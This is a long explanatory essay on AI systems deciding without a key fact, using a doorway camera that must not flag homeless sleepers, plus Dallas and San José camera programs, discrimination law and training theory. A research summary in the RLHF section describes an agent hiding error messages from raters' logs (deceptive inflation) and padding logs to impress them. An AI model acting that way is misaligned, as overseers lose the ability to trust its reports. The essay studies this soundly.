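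These results are useful for lenders with a table of named features, but they transfer poorly to a camera. The test examines one feature at a time, and Sharma notes that several features can each fall below the threshold and still reveal the group together. The backpack, the shoes and the coats would each pass at *B* = 19, although 96% of sleepers with all three are homeless. A single pixel reveals even less than a backpack does. The test also requires known or estimated housing status for a sample of people, and an operator committed to withholding that fact from the system may not have this data. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

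### When the law prohibits a proxy

American anti-discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic, or arguably a proxy for it, to make a decision. A disparate impact claim starts with unequal outcomes, whatever caused them, and the employer or lender may then defend its practice as a business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high-school diploma requirement excluded Black workers at a higher rate and had little to do with performance on the job.

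A strong correlation with a protected characteristic is not enough to decide whether using an attribute is acceptable. Datta and colleagues noted in 2017 that US law did not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies even when highly correlated with race, though several states have since banned hair discrimination by statute. Under their definition of proxy discrimination, an algorithm therefore finds the proxy use and people judge whether it is acceptable.

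Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, apply a similar division to European law. They argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly through a proxy that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Direct discrimination, unlike indirect discrimination, generally has no justification defense. A claimant would have to show both that the feature could stand in for the characteristic and that the system used it that way. A backpack would probably not meet the first requirement, since more than a third of the sleepers who have one are not homeless.

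US regulators have not given a number for any of this. In a 2026 interview study by Black and colleagues, which Sharma quotes, fair-lending practitioners said there was still no "concrete, crispy, guidance". It is also unsettled whether a company may lawfully use demographic data to adjust its features as Sharma proposes.

In the doorway case, the law is useful mostly as a model, because US federal anti-discrimination statutes cover characteristics such as race, sex and disability but not housing status. An operator that promises only to obey those statutes has not promised to avoid discriminating by housing status. If it promises more, it has to decide for itself which proxies are acceptable.

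### The same data can target people or exempt them

If the rest of the input reveals housing status almost perfectly, leaving out the field achieves little, because the classifier can learn to infer it whenever that helps match the labels. But the operator could also use the same data to keep the promise under the outcome reading, by suppressing every alert about a person whom the input shows to be homeless.

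Suppose the input reveals nothing about housing status. The system can neither single out homeless people, by design or by accident, nor exempt them. The violation share stays at about 30%, as with the coin toss.

No choice of data can prevent targeting and still permit exemption, because both depend on the same information. If a score is high for homeless people, one operator can suppress the alerts above a threshold and another can send only those. Blurring the backpacks would stop anyone from targeting sleepers by their backpacks, but it would also end the policy of suppressing alerts about people with backpacks, which avoided 240 of the 300 violations. An operator that follows the process reading therefore wants footage that reveals as little as possible about housing, while one that follows the outcome reading wants footage that reveals as much as possible. Building a score to exempt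 people serves only the outcome reading, and someone else could later use it to target them.

Most real systems fall between these extremes, and they can flag the group more often without inferring who belongs to it. Suppose people stop near the building 100,000 times a year, and homeless people make 1,500 of those visits. The two-minute rule produces its usual 1,000 alerts, 300 of them about homeless people. A visit by a homeless person then leads to an alert 20% of the time, and a visit by anyone else about 0.7% of the time. The rule treats everyone who lies down for two minutes alike, but it flags visits by homeless people about 28 times as often because people with nowhere else to sleep are more likely to sleep in doorways.

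The two measures of a proxy give different results for this rule. In Sharma's test, lying down for two minutes has a Bayes factor of 28. The threshold at *B* = 19 is 22%, and 30% of the people who lay down are homeless, so the behavior counts as a proxy. On the association measure that Datta and colleagues use, the same behavior scores only about 0.05, which means it is almost unrelated to homelessness. Most visits by homeless people involve no lying down, and most people who lie down are not homeless, so neither fact predicts the other well. Sharma's test measures how much the behavior shifts the odds that someone is homeless, even if the behavior is rare.

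An alert raises the chance that a visitor is homeless from 1.5% to 30%. The behavior itself provides that information, even without details such as backpacks or coats. As long as a system flags people for sleeping outdoors, it will have some information about their housing status, no matter how many other details the operator removes.

### Trash trucks in Dallas

The largest recent example of this in-between case concerns houses in Dallas. In December 2025, the city announced that its council had approved AI cameras for the trucks that collect brush and bulky trash. The cameras photograph the curb line from the street and blur faces and license plates. Software checks the images for visible problems such as debris piles and illegal dumping.

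TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* reports that tests began in April 2026 with 100 cameras on 50 trucks. The software also checks for tall grass, litter and structural problems, and gives each property a "blight score" from 1 to 4. One owner received a 2 for the paint on a chimney. The cameras found at least one possible violation on more than 21,000 properties. The city initially reported about 1,800 courtesy notices, which can lead to fines if the owner does not fix the problem. Brown's (2026) *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* reported almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations by September 18.

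The local television station NBC 5 obtained the city's records and found that the zip codes with the most flagged violations were concentrated in the lower-income southern part of the city, according to Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels*. NBC 5 also reported that the citations fall disproportionately on homeowners who may not be able to afford repairs (Corning, 2026, *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*).

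Dallas did not promise to spare poor homeowners, so these findings do not show that it broke a commitment. They do show that the blurring has little to do with who receives a notice. The blurring hides who is standing in the yard, but the city needs the address to send a notice, and an address reveals a good deal about income. The condition of a roof can also indicate income, since repairs cost money.

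In defense of the program, the city says its vendor, City Detect, trained its models on images from different neighborhoods, building styles and seasons to reduce biased detections. City Detect says that it photographs only what is visible from public space, has no say in enforcement and earns nothing per citation. City of Dallas' *Update on the Use of AI-Powered Camera Technology* (2025), a briefing to the council, lists voluntary compliance through educational notices among the program's purposes. Varied training images could reduce errors that fall more heavily on some neighborhoods, but they would not change the pattern if the software is accurate and the southern districts have more violations.

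Some evidence suggests that they do. Researchers at the University of North Texas compared blight across the city in 2011 and 2021, years before the cameras arrived, and found that most of the worst-affected census tracts were in southern neighborhoods. The Dallas Express (2023) reported more than 177,000 code violations so far that year, with the highest numbers in southern Dallas. Two of the city's 14 council districts accounted for about 29% of them. The violation counts are weaker evidence than they look because they depend partly on where residents complain and inspectors go.

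The clustering therefore does not prove that the software uses a proxy. The same map could result from more violations in the south, more software errors on older houses, or more houses in some zip codes. The last is possible because NBC 5's ranking, as Gizmodo reports it, uses counts rather than rates. To separate these explanations, someone would have to inspect a sample of properties in both parts of the city and compare how often the software flags houses in the same condition. Even if the software were perfectly accurate, it would still be unclear whether peeling paint is a legitimate reason for a notice or a proxy for being unable to pay a painter.

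Council member Chad West objected to the program's effect rather than to how the software decides, warning that it could become "a tax on the poor". He proposed cutting the funding for Dallas's three-year, $2.5 million contract, then agreed to set the proposal aside until a council hearing scheduled for December 2026. Rochester, New York, ended its red-light camera program in 2016, partly because drivers from low-income neighborhoods received the most tickets, according to ProPublica.

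## Should the system infer the hidden characteristic in order to exempt people?

An operator that reads its promise as one about outcomes may stop trying to keep housing status out of the system and have the system estimate it instead. The system would then suppress alerts about anyone who is probably homeless. Only the outcome reading allows this, but under that reading it can prevent most violations if the cues are good.

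### Choosing a threshold

The system gathers cues, such as the backpack, the worn shoes and the layers of coats. It combines them into a probability that the person is homeless, and it suppresses the alert if that probability reaches the operator's threshold.

Suppose again that each cue appears with 80% of homeless sleepers and 20% of the others, and that the cues occur independently within each group. The year's 1,000 alerts then divide as follows:

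| Cues present | Homeless | Others | Probability of homelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 154 | 6 | 96% |
| 2 | 115 | 67 | 63% |
| 1 | 29 | 269 | 10% |
| 0 | 2 | 358 | Under 1% |

Exactly two cues give only 63%, because the missing third cue is evidence that the person has a home. The operator can now compare thresholds:

| Suppress the alert at | Flags left | Violations | Lost permitted flags | Violation share |
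|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| 90% or more | 840 | 146 | 6 | 17% |
| 50% or more | 658 | 31 | 73 | 5% |
| 5% or more | 360 | 2 | 342 | Under 1% |
| Any probability | 0 | 0 | 700 | No flags |

As the threshold falls, preventing each additional violation means losing more permitted flags. Lowering it from 90% to 50% prevents 115 more violations and loses 67 more permitted flags. Lowering it again to 5% prevents only 29 more violations and loses another 269 permitted flags. That second step is worthwhile only if a violation is more than nine times as bad as a permitted flag is good. Even at 5%, the system flags two homeless people who show none of the cues.

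These are strong cues by the usual standards. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of proxies by training a model to predict the protected characteristic from the other data and computing the model's AUC. For the doorway's three cues, the AUC is about 0.94.

The probabilities also depend on the building and the weather. Where only 5% of sleepers are homeless, a sleeper who shows all three cues has a 77% chance of being homeless, rather than 96%. On a freezing night, wearing several coats is weaker evidence of homelessness because housed people do it too.

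The estimate can be a verbal grade instead of a number. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) gives a language model a similar task with UK police incident logs. The model first quotes up to two passages that suggest homelessness, then grades them. Evidence is "strong" if it directly discusses homelessness or a service specifically for homeless people. It is "moderate" if homelessness is the most likely explanation for the indirect clues, which is roughly a 50% threshold. But unlike a doorway camera's footage, a police log may contain an officer's statement that a man is homeless.

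### San José's lived-in vehicles

San José, California, has tried this kind of inference. In December 2023, the city began sending a Toyota sedan with half a dozen small cameras through its southern neighborhoods to film parked cars and RVs, according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* Four companies ran the footage through their software to determine whether people were living in the vehicles. One of them, Xloop Digital, looked for litter on the road, lines of parked RVs and out-of-place objects, such as a coffee maker on a dashboard.

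Mayor Matt Mahan said the city had no interest in the identities of people living outside, but needed to know where all the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". The companies told their software to ignore faces and license plates. This protects people's names but little else, because anyone who knows where an RV is parked can knock on its door.

Governing reported that, as of 2024, the software had identified lived-in RVs with about 70% accuracy and lived-in cars only about 10% to 15% of the time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarizes the results of the first phase through July 2024, gives similar numbers but describes them as 70% for detecting recreational vehicles and 12.5% for detecting lived-in vehicles. By that description, the 70% may mean only that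 the software could recognize an RV, which is much easier than telling whether anyone lives in it.

Neither account defines "accuracy." If the software found 12.5% of the lived-in vehicles, an equally good exemption in the doorway would prevent about 38 of the 300 violations and leave 262. If instead 12.5% of the vehicles it marked were lived-in, seven of every eight exemptions would go to the wrong vehicle, though that might still be far better than chance on a street where very few people live in cars.

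The standard for judging the software's accuracy is uncertain too. City staff checked its results by reviewing the test footage, which works well for potholes. If they checked lived-in vehicles the same way, they were also guessing whether someone lived inside from clues like the coffee maker.

San José has since moved away from this task but has not clearly abandoned it. In 2024 the city was considering tent encampments as the next target, but it dropped them from the pilot because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. The city's news release on the second phase, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the software learned to spot. It reports accuracy only for potholes (97%) and trash (88%), so it does not update the 2024 vehicle figures.

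The second phase has a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation and extends to bike lanes and sidewalks. By November 2025, the city had put cameras on street sweepers and was adding them to parking enforcement vehicles (McMurray, 2025, *AI-powered cameras mounted on cars and street sweepers are spotting road hazards*). Stephen Caines, the city's chief innovation officer, said staff were still asking departments "what exactly they want to detect, and why" (Government Technology, *San Jose to Expand AI-Powered Road Safety Pilot*).

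Today's models would probably do better than the software of 2024. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites research in which vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, inferred socioeconomic status and lifestyle from seemingly innocuous pictures. Several pictures of the same person reveal more than one does. But if a woman sleeps in an ordinary car and clears the dashboard every morning, even an excellent model may find no sign of it in the pictures. Masaf Dawood, a vice president at Xloop Digital, expected accuracy to improve with thousands more images but did not think anyone should promise 100%.

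### The case for inference

A system that ignores a characteristic cannot protect the people who have it. In its pilot, for example, San José dropped encampment detection but kept the trash detector, and the U.S. Department of Transportation notes concerns that the trash detector could misidentify encampments. If the software cannot recognize an encampment, it has no basis for leaving one out of a report about trash.

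The doorway numbers support the same argument. With a 50% threshold, the operator reduces violations to 31 and loses 73 of its 700 permitted flags. If it switched off alerts at random until violations fell to 31, it would lose about 628 permitted flags.

Inference can also reach people who never ask for help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes work with Allegheny County's Department of Human Services on rental assistance. The researchers combined county, state and court records to predict which people facing eviction would become homeless, whether or not they had contacted the county. Their models identified 28% of the people who became homeless after the existing process overlooked them.

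The county has two advantages over the doorway operator. Its records give much more information about a person's housing than a coat does, and anyone the model selects by mistake gets an offer of help with the rent.

### The case against

An operator that reversed the 50% threshold to target homeless people would send 342 alerts a year, and 269 of them (79%) would be correct. The change would need no new cameras, data or training.

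An operator may not intend this when it builds the detector, but policies change. San José officials said in 2024 that the vehicle detections would show outreach teams where to go. Todd Langton, who runs the advocacy group Agape Silicon Valley, feared the detections would "turbo charge" the removal of RVs. The council had already agreed that year to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools. In 2025, it approved a plan allowing police to arrest homeless people who refuse several offers of shelter, KQED reported. Television coverage of the pilot that September described its aim as keeping roads clear of dumping, potholes and lived-in vehicles (Dorsey, 2025, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*).

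None of this shows that San José used the detections for enforcement, and its chief information officer said that his department shared nothing with the police during the pilot. The city's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* prohibits using the footage to identify an individual or to monitor people engaged in legal activity, and requires the city to delete or de-identify the data within a month. But police may request stored footage, and the rule about legal activity protects fewer people when sleeping outside becomes a crime. KQED's *Look, There's Nowhere Else to Go* explains that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Grants Pass v. Johnson*, cities may arrest people for sleeping outside even when they have nowhere else to sleep.

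Developers of such tools have worried about this too. Andrea Vallebueno and Yong Suk Lee trained a model to find eight signs of urban decay in street images, including tents, graffiti and broken windows. They labeled objects rather than people so that the model would not associate decay with anyone's race. They still warned that others could use the index to justify harmful policies, according to Stanford HAI's *Detecting Signs of Urban Decay* (2022).

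Exemption also produces sensitive information that did not exist before. If the system logs what it suppresses, the log is a list of people who are probably homeless and when and where they sleep. In the doorway, that list would have 342 entries, 73 of them wrong. The operator could discard each score immediately, but then it could not show anyone which alerts it had suppressed or why. Some people mind the footage itself. Tami Rule, who moved into an RV in San José after a fire destroyed her apartment, told reporters that her biggest concern was people gawking at the bins of clothes and potted plants outside it.

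All 31 remaining violations at the 50% threshold involve homeless people with one cue or none, such as a man who lost his apartment last week and still has a good coat. Tent detectors have a similar gap. *Survey of City-Wide Homelessness Detection Through Environmental Sensing* (Gersey, Allegrette and colleagues, 2025) describes one that finds tents in satellite images with a success rate of 73.68%, but many homeless people sleep in makeshift shelters, in sleeping bags or on bare ground.

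A lower threshold helps only people who show some sign that the detector can use. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A New Lens on Homelessness*, searched about 1.9 million street images of San Francisco for tents. They chose a lenient threshold to miss fewer tents, then removed false detections by hand, such as commercial tents and vehicles covered with tarps. A tent detector would miss people living in RVs at any threshold, and the study excludes them. The researchers had time to check about 2,000 images because they wanted to map trends, while a guard needs an alert the same night.

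Finally, people can imitate the cues. A thief who learns that a backpack and old shoes suppress the alarm can bring both. A chatbot that guesses a requester's purpose has the same problem, because a burglar can learn to write like a locksmith.

Whether the exemption is worth these risks depends mostly on how good the cues are. With the doorway's three cues, an operator prevents about nine in ten violations, a serious benefit to weigh against the danger of misuse. If a detector finds only one lived-in vehicle in eight, most violations still occur and much of the danger remains.

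### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that a provider can hardly detect indirect discrimination against a group without knowing who belongs to it, yet the GDPR has no specific exemption for using such data to detect discrimination.

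Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article's conditions into a checklist. Among other things, the provider must record why other data, such as anonymized or synthetic data, would not have been enough. It should log every access to the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

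*It's complicated* (2025) points out that the permission applies only to high-risk systems. A private building's loitering camera may well fall outside that category. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, so an operator should check the text in force.

Article 10(5) suits a provider that uses sensitive labels only to test a model for bias and correct it. It fits poorly with a system that sorts people every night, because the provider never reaches the point where it has corrected the bias and can delete the data. Reusing the data is also a problem. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that an employer violates both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses the data for something else.

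Housing status is not one of the GDPR's special categories, so an operator would not need Article 10(5) merely to estimate it. The operator would still need a lawful basis to process the personal data and could not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. That rule should make it illegal to turn an exemption score into a targeting score, though it doesn't make the change technically harder. The cues may also reveal information in a special category, such as a person's health. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal such information receive the same protection.

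### Is housing status a protected characteristic?

EU discrimination law and data protection law cover different lists of characteristics. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that political opinions and trade union membership are special categories under the GDPR but that the EU's non-discrimination directives do not protect them. Housing status is on neither list. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns that most non-discrimination statutes cover only certain characteristics, so an AI system can treat people unfairly by sorting them into classes that no statute covers. A homeless person might still have a claim if the practice also disadvantages a protected group, such as disabled people.

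Since 2016, France has prohibited discrimination against people for being particularly vulnerable because of their economic situation, if the vulnerability is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. An operator in France that estimates whether users are poor may find it harder to argue later that it didn't know they were vulnerable.

In the United States, legal protection for homeless people varies by jurisdiction. Rhode Island (2012) and Illinois (2013) passed laws against denying people rights, privileges or access to public services "solely because" they are homeless. That wording is close to the process reading, and a rule that flags everyone who lies down for two minutes would probably satisfy it. The District of Columbia added homeless status to its Human Rights Act in 2022. The act, which covers housing, employment and public accommodations, also prohibits practices with a discriminatory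 effect, so it is closer to the outcome reading.

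## What does a model learn, and do, when the deciding fact is missing?

An operator chooses the thresholds and exemptions described so far, but much of a model's behavior comes from its training. The operator therefore needs to know what a model learns from examples in which housing status decides the right answer but never appears.

### Training on identical clips

Suppose an outreach worker finds out where each of the year's 1,000 sleepers lives. Labelers use her findings to mark 700 clips "flag" and 300 "do not flag", though all the clips are identical. Engineers train a model on the clips and labels, but not on her findings.

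Let *r* be the probability that the model gives to the label "flag". Engineers usually train classifiers and language models to minimize log loss, which is −log *r* for a clip labeled "flag" and −log(1 − *r*) for a clip labeled "do not flag". The average over the 1,000 clips is

−0.7 log *r* − 0.3 log(1 − *r*).

The slope of the average loss is −0.7/*r* + 0.3/(1 − *r*), which is zero when 0.7(1 − *r*) = 0.3*r*, or *r* = 0.7. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest there. With natural logarithms, the average loss at 0.7 is 0.61. A model that predicted 99% would have an average loss of 1.39, because it would give the correct answer a probability of only 1% on 300 clips.

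The model has correctly learned that 70% of the people in such clips belong to the permitted class. But a system that picks the more likely answer flags every clip, so it breaks the promise 300 times, even though the labelers marked all 300 of those clips "do not flag".

Language models often pick an answer at random, according to the probability they assign to each one. As with the coin toss, this leaves the violation share at about 30%, and the model might flag a clip on one run and not on the next.

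Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for each, can remove even the 70% estimate. If the reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, a model that flags with probability *r* earns an average of 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*. This average is highest when *r* is 1, so training pushes the model toward always flagging.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in general. Training on log loss tends to produce probabilities that match real frequencies, because otherwise simply rescaling them would lower the loss. Later reinforcement learning can undo this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", then "I don't know" is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for it.

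"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If "flag" is right 70% of the time, answering "flag" would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know", which earns 0.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead had a small language model state its confidence with each answer, and deducted the squared difference between that confidence and the result from its reward. They trained it on questions with up to two of the deciding paragraphs removed. Ordinary right-or-wrong training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points, with accuracy almost unchanged (62.1%, compared with 63.0%).

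In the doorway example, this reward would still favor the answer "flag" for every clip, now with a stated confidence of 70%. The operator would at least learn that each flag has an estimated 30% chance of being wrong.

### When the raters lack the fact too

The labelers in that example had the outreach worker's answers. Companies more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and engineers fit a reward model to predict which output people prefer, then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The people who compare alerts may have only the footage.

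*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who observe only part of what happened. In its model, a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and chooses whatever seems best on average under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the system to do what looks good to the raters, which may differ from what is good.

Suppose a violation is twice as bad as a permitted flag is good. At the true rate of 30% homeless among sleepers, flagging is slightly better on average than staying silent. But if the raters believe that half of all sleepers are homeless, they will prefer silence, and the system will learn to stay silent. Collecting more ratings from people with the same belief would not correct the error.

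The analysis by Lang and colleagues mainly concerns systems that observe more than their raters do. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the raters read. If the raters seldom suspect that an empty log conceals a failure, training favors hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent does a worse job in order to make a better impression, for example by printing a long log that the user does not want. They prove that if such training produces behavior worse than the best available, that behavior shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the raters.

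An operator can give the doorway system the deciding fact and still not fix it if the raters lack that fact. Suppose the door reader now sends the resident's name to the system on Tuesday, but the raters still see only video. The two nights look the same to them, so they rate an alert the same way on both, and training gives the system no reason to use the name.

Developers could try to correct for what the raters cannot observe. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed to find the best behavior, and it worked in three. In the fourth, the ratings were compatible with more than one view of what the raters wanted, so developers could not have identified the right one even with a perfect model of the raters' beliefs.

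*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the correction further by interpreting each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed the system had done. It describes an early experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *RLHS* (2025) instead has people judge an output after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In the doorway case, that would help only if the simulation included where the man lives.

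A different problem arises in the opposite case, when the raters have a fact that the model lacks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a fact hidden context and proves that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks each option by how often it wins, a voting rule called the Borda count, and not by its average value. Suppose well-informed raters compare flagging with silence for the 1,000 clips. Flagging wins 700 times, so the reward model ranks it higher. Because a comparison records which option a rater preferred but not by how much, the ranking would be the same even if a violation were ten times as bad as a permitted flag is good. Under the cost rule, the model should then flag nobody.

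Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of values for each option instead of one number. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that the ratings depend on something missing from the input, but the range does not supply the missing fact.

### A rule without the fact

Today an operator might skip training and simply write "do not flag homeless people" in a general-purpose model's instructions. The model can probably explain the instruction, give examples, and apply it correctly to a written story that states where everyone lives. But in the doorway example, the model receives the same instruction on both nights, so Xiao's result still applies.

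A chatbot told not to help burglars is in the same position when a resident and a burglar send it the same question about a lock.

On the process reading, the instruction may even make things worse. A model that flags anyone who lies down for two minutes has no reason to consider housing status. Once the instruction mentions homeless people, the model has to judge who is homeless, and it can do so only by appearance.

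*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits tests that ask models to apply written policies. It calls a decision underdetermined when the policy, question and case do not settle the outcome. One legal test asks about tax but omits the table of rates needed to answer, so a wrong answer does not show whether the model misapplied the rule or never had it. The doorway example gives the whole rule but lacks a fact about the case, and a wrong alert there is just as hard to interpret.

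A model in this position can respond in several ways:

| Response | Result over the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Guess from appearance, such as a backpack | 60 violations, 140 lost permitted flags |
| Flag everyone | 300 violations, no lost permitted flags |
| Flag nobody | No violations, 700 lost permitted flags |
| Ask | Depends on whether someone can answer, and answers truthfully |
| Report uncertainty | The guard learns that the chance of homelessness is 30% and has to decide |

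*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for choosing among them. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel "my reservation" and the agent finds two. The agent may act once its evidence rules out every case in which the request's assumption is false, once the user has said which reservation to cancel, or once it has disclosed its doubt while the act can still be undone. The doorway system meets none of these conditions. The footage fits both men, nobody has told the system who is there, and adding a note of doubt to the alert does not help much because a guard cannot undo waking someone.

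### Doorbell videos and the police

The closest experiment to the doorway used real home-security footage. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 videos that Ring owners in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted publicly on Neighbors in 2019. Each video showed one person. Paid annotators identified a theft or attempted break-in in 365 videos and no crime in the other 563, where someone waited at the door, left quickly or talked to a resident.

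The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, leading models at the time, up to ten frames from each video. They told the models that the frames showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home, then asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" Each model answered each question three times per video.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
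| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended calling the police, all videos | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Recommended calling the police, no crime identified | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time, and its percentages exclude those refusals. Gemini and Claude often gave ambiguous answers, which count toward the totals but not as recommendations.

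The models recommended calling the police far more often than they identified a crime. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a person standing at a door with some papers was not committing a crime. But when asked whether to call the police, it said yes, because the papers might be someone else's mail. The frames could not show who the papers belonged to.

Jain and colleagues then fitted a linear regression for each model to estimate how the rate of "yes" answers varied with each factor when the others stayed the same. The factors included the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and census data on the neighborhood. Night raised the predicted rate of police recommendations by 33 to 48 percentage points. The predicted rate was lower in an all-white neighborhood than in one with no white residents, by about 31 points for GPT-4 and 16 points for Gemini. Claude's difference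 of 9 points was not statistically significant.

Nobody had told the models where the videos came from. If the association is real, the footage must contain clues to the neighborhood, which would be a case of redundant encoding. Darker skin did not significantly raise the predicted rate for any model, and it slightly lowered the rate for Gemini. The researchers suspect that developers had paid much more attention to skin tone than to neighborhoods.

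The study's design cannot show that a neighborhood's racial makeup caused the recommendations, because houses, streets and clothing also differ between neighborhoods. The regressions explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the answers. Without the regression adjustments, all three models recommended calling the police about equally often in majority-white and minority neighborhoods when there was no crime. For videos with a crime, Gemini's unadjusted rate was higher in majority-white neighborhoods (64.7%) than in minority neighborhoods (51.8%).

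The study also cannot show how often the models were wrong. "No crime" means that the annotators identified none, and they, like the models, did not know the visitor's intentions. The annotators also watched the videos, while the models received only still frames. The researchers did not ask people the police question for comparison, and owners had chosen which videos to post, many of them because something seemed suspicious. The researchers also never supplied the missing context, so the study does not show whether a line such as "this man is the neighbor" would have changed the answers.

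A newer study, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), had eleven language models assign priorities to emergency calls and measured how much the priority changed with demographic details. For violent events in progress, where the description settled the right priority, the average change was 0.015 on the study's scale. For calls about matters such as loitering or abandoned property, where the description left the priority open, it was 0.207. The 34 largest changes all came from these calls. Religious appearance had more effect than gender or race.

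This fits the idea that models rely on who a person seems to be when the deciding facts are missing. They can do the same with images. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes models that guessed people's jobs from photographs. Some took a turban as a sign that the person was a farmer, and one called a picture of an African man a mugshot and labeled him a criminal.

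### Noticing that something is missing

The models in the doorbell study are now more than two years old. ClueProbe, the newest test of the same ability, covers ten video models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about 598 everyday videos. A model should answer if the video shows the answer, make a hedged guess if it contains only clues, and refuse if it shows nothing relevant. For example, "Is this man homeless?" would call for a guess if the man had bedding and a loaded cart, and for a refusal if he had only a coat.

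When the prompt asked only for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra refused to answer 47.9% of the questions that could not be answered from the video, Gemini refused 39.4%, and the weakest model refused 2.9%. When the video contained only clues to the answer, the models gave a definite answer at least 92.8% of the time. These answers usually fitted the clues, but the models stated them as facts. A guard would read that a homeless man was in the doorway, without being told that the model had inferred this from a cart.

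A prompt that explicitly allowed guesses and refusals helped. With it, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and made a suitable guess on 49.8% of the questions with clues. Most other models mainly refused more often, even when they could have made a reasonable guess.

Blank video is a poor test of this ability because both GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini refused more often when the researchers blanked the video than when a normal scene lacked the answer. The doorway is a normal scene, in which nothing looks missing. Some models don't refuse even when the gap is obvious. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four models 1,300 questions about images without supplying the images, and three never refused.

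*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested sixteen models, most of them at least a generation old, on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tests, such as a ball rolling toward a bin. In one version of each pair, a single change made the outcome impossible to determine. Individual models declined to answer between 3% and 49% of these versions. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the range rose to between 34% and 86%.

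The researchers also trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity. It could often distinguish the impossible versions from the possible ones, with an AUC of up to 0.91, even though the model seldom declined to answer. Strengthening or weakening that internal signal made the model decline more or less often. So the model had information about the gap that it did not express. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to report uncertainty, but the signal indicates only that evidence is missing and would not supply the missing fact, such as the man's address.

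Text-only models show a similar pattern. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary fact. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that the fact was missing and then answered anyway.

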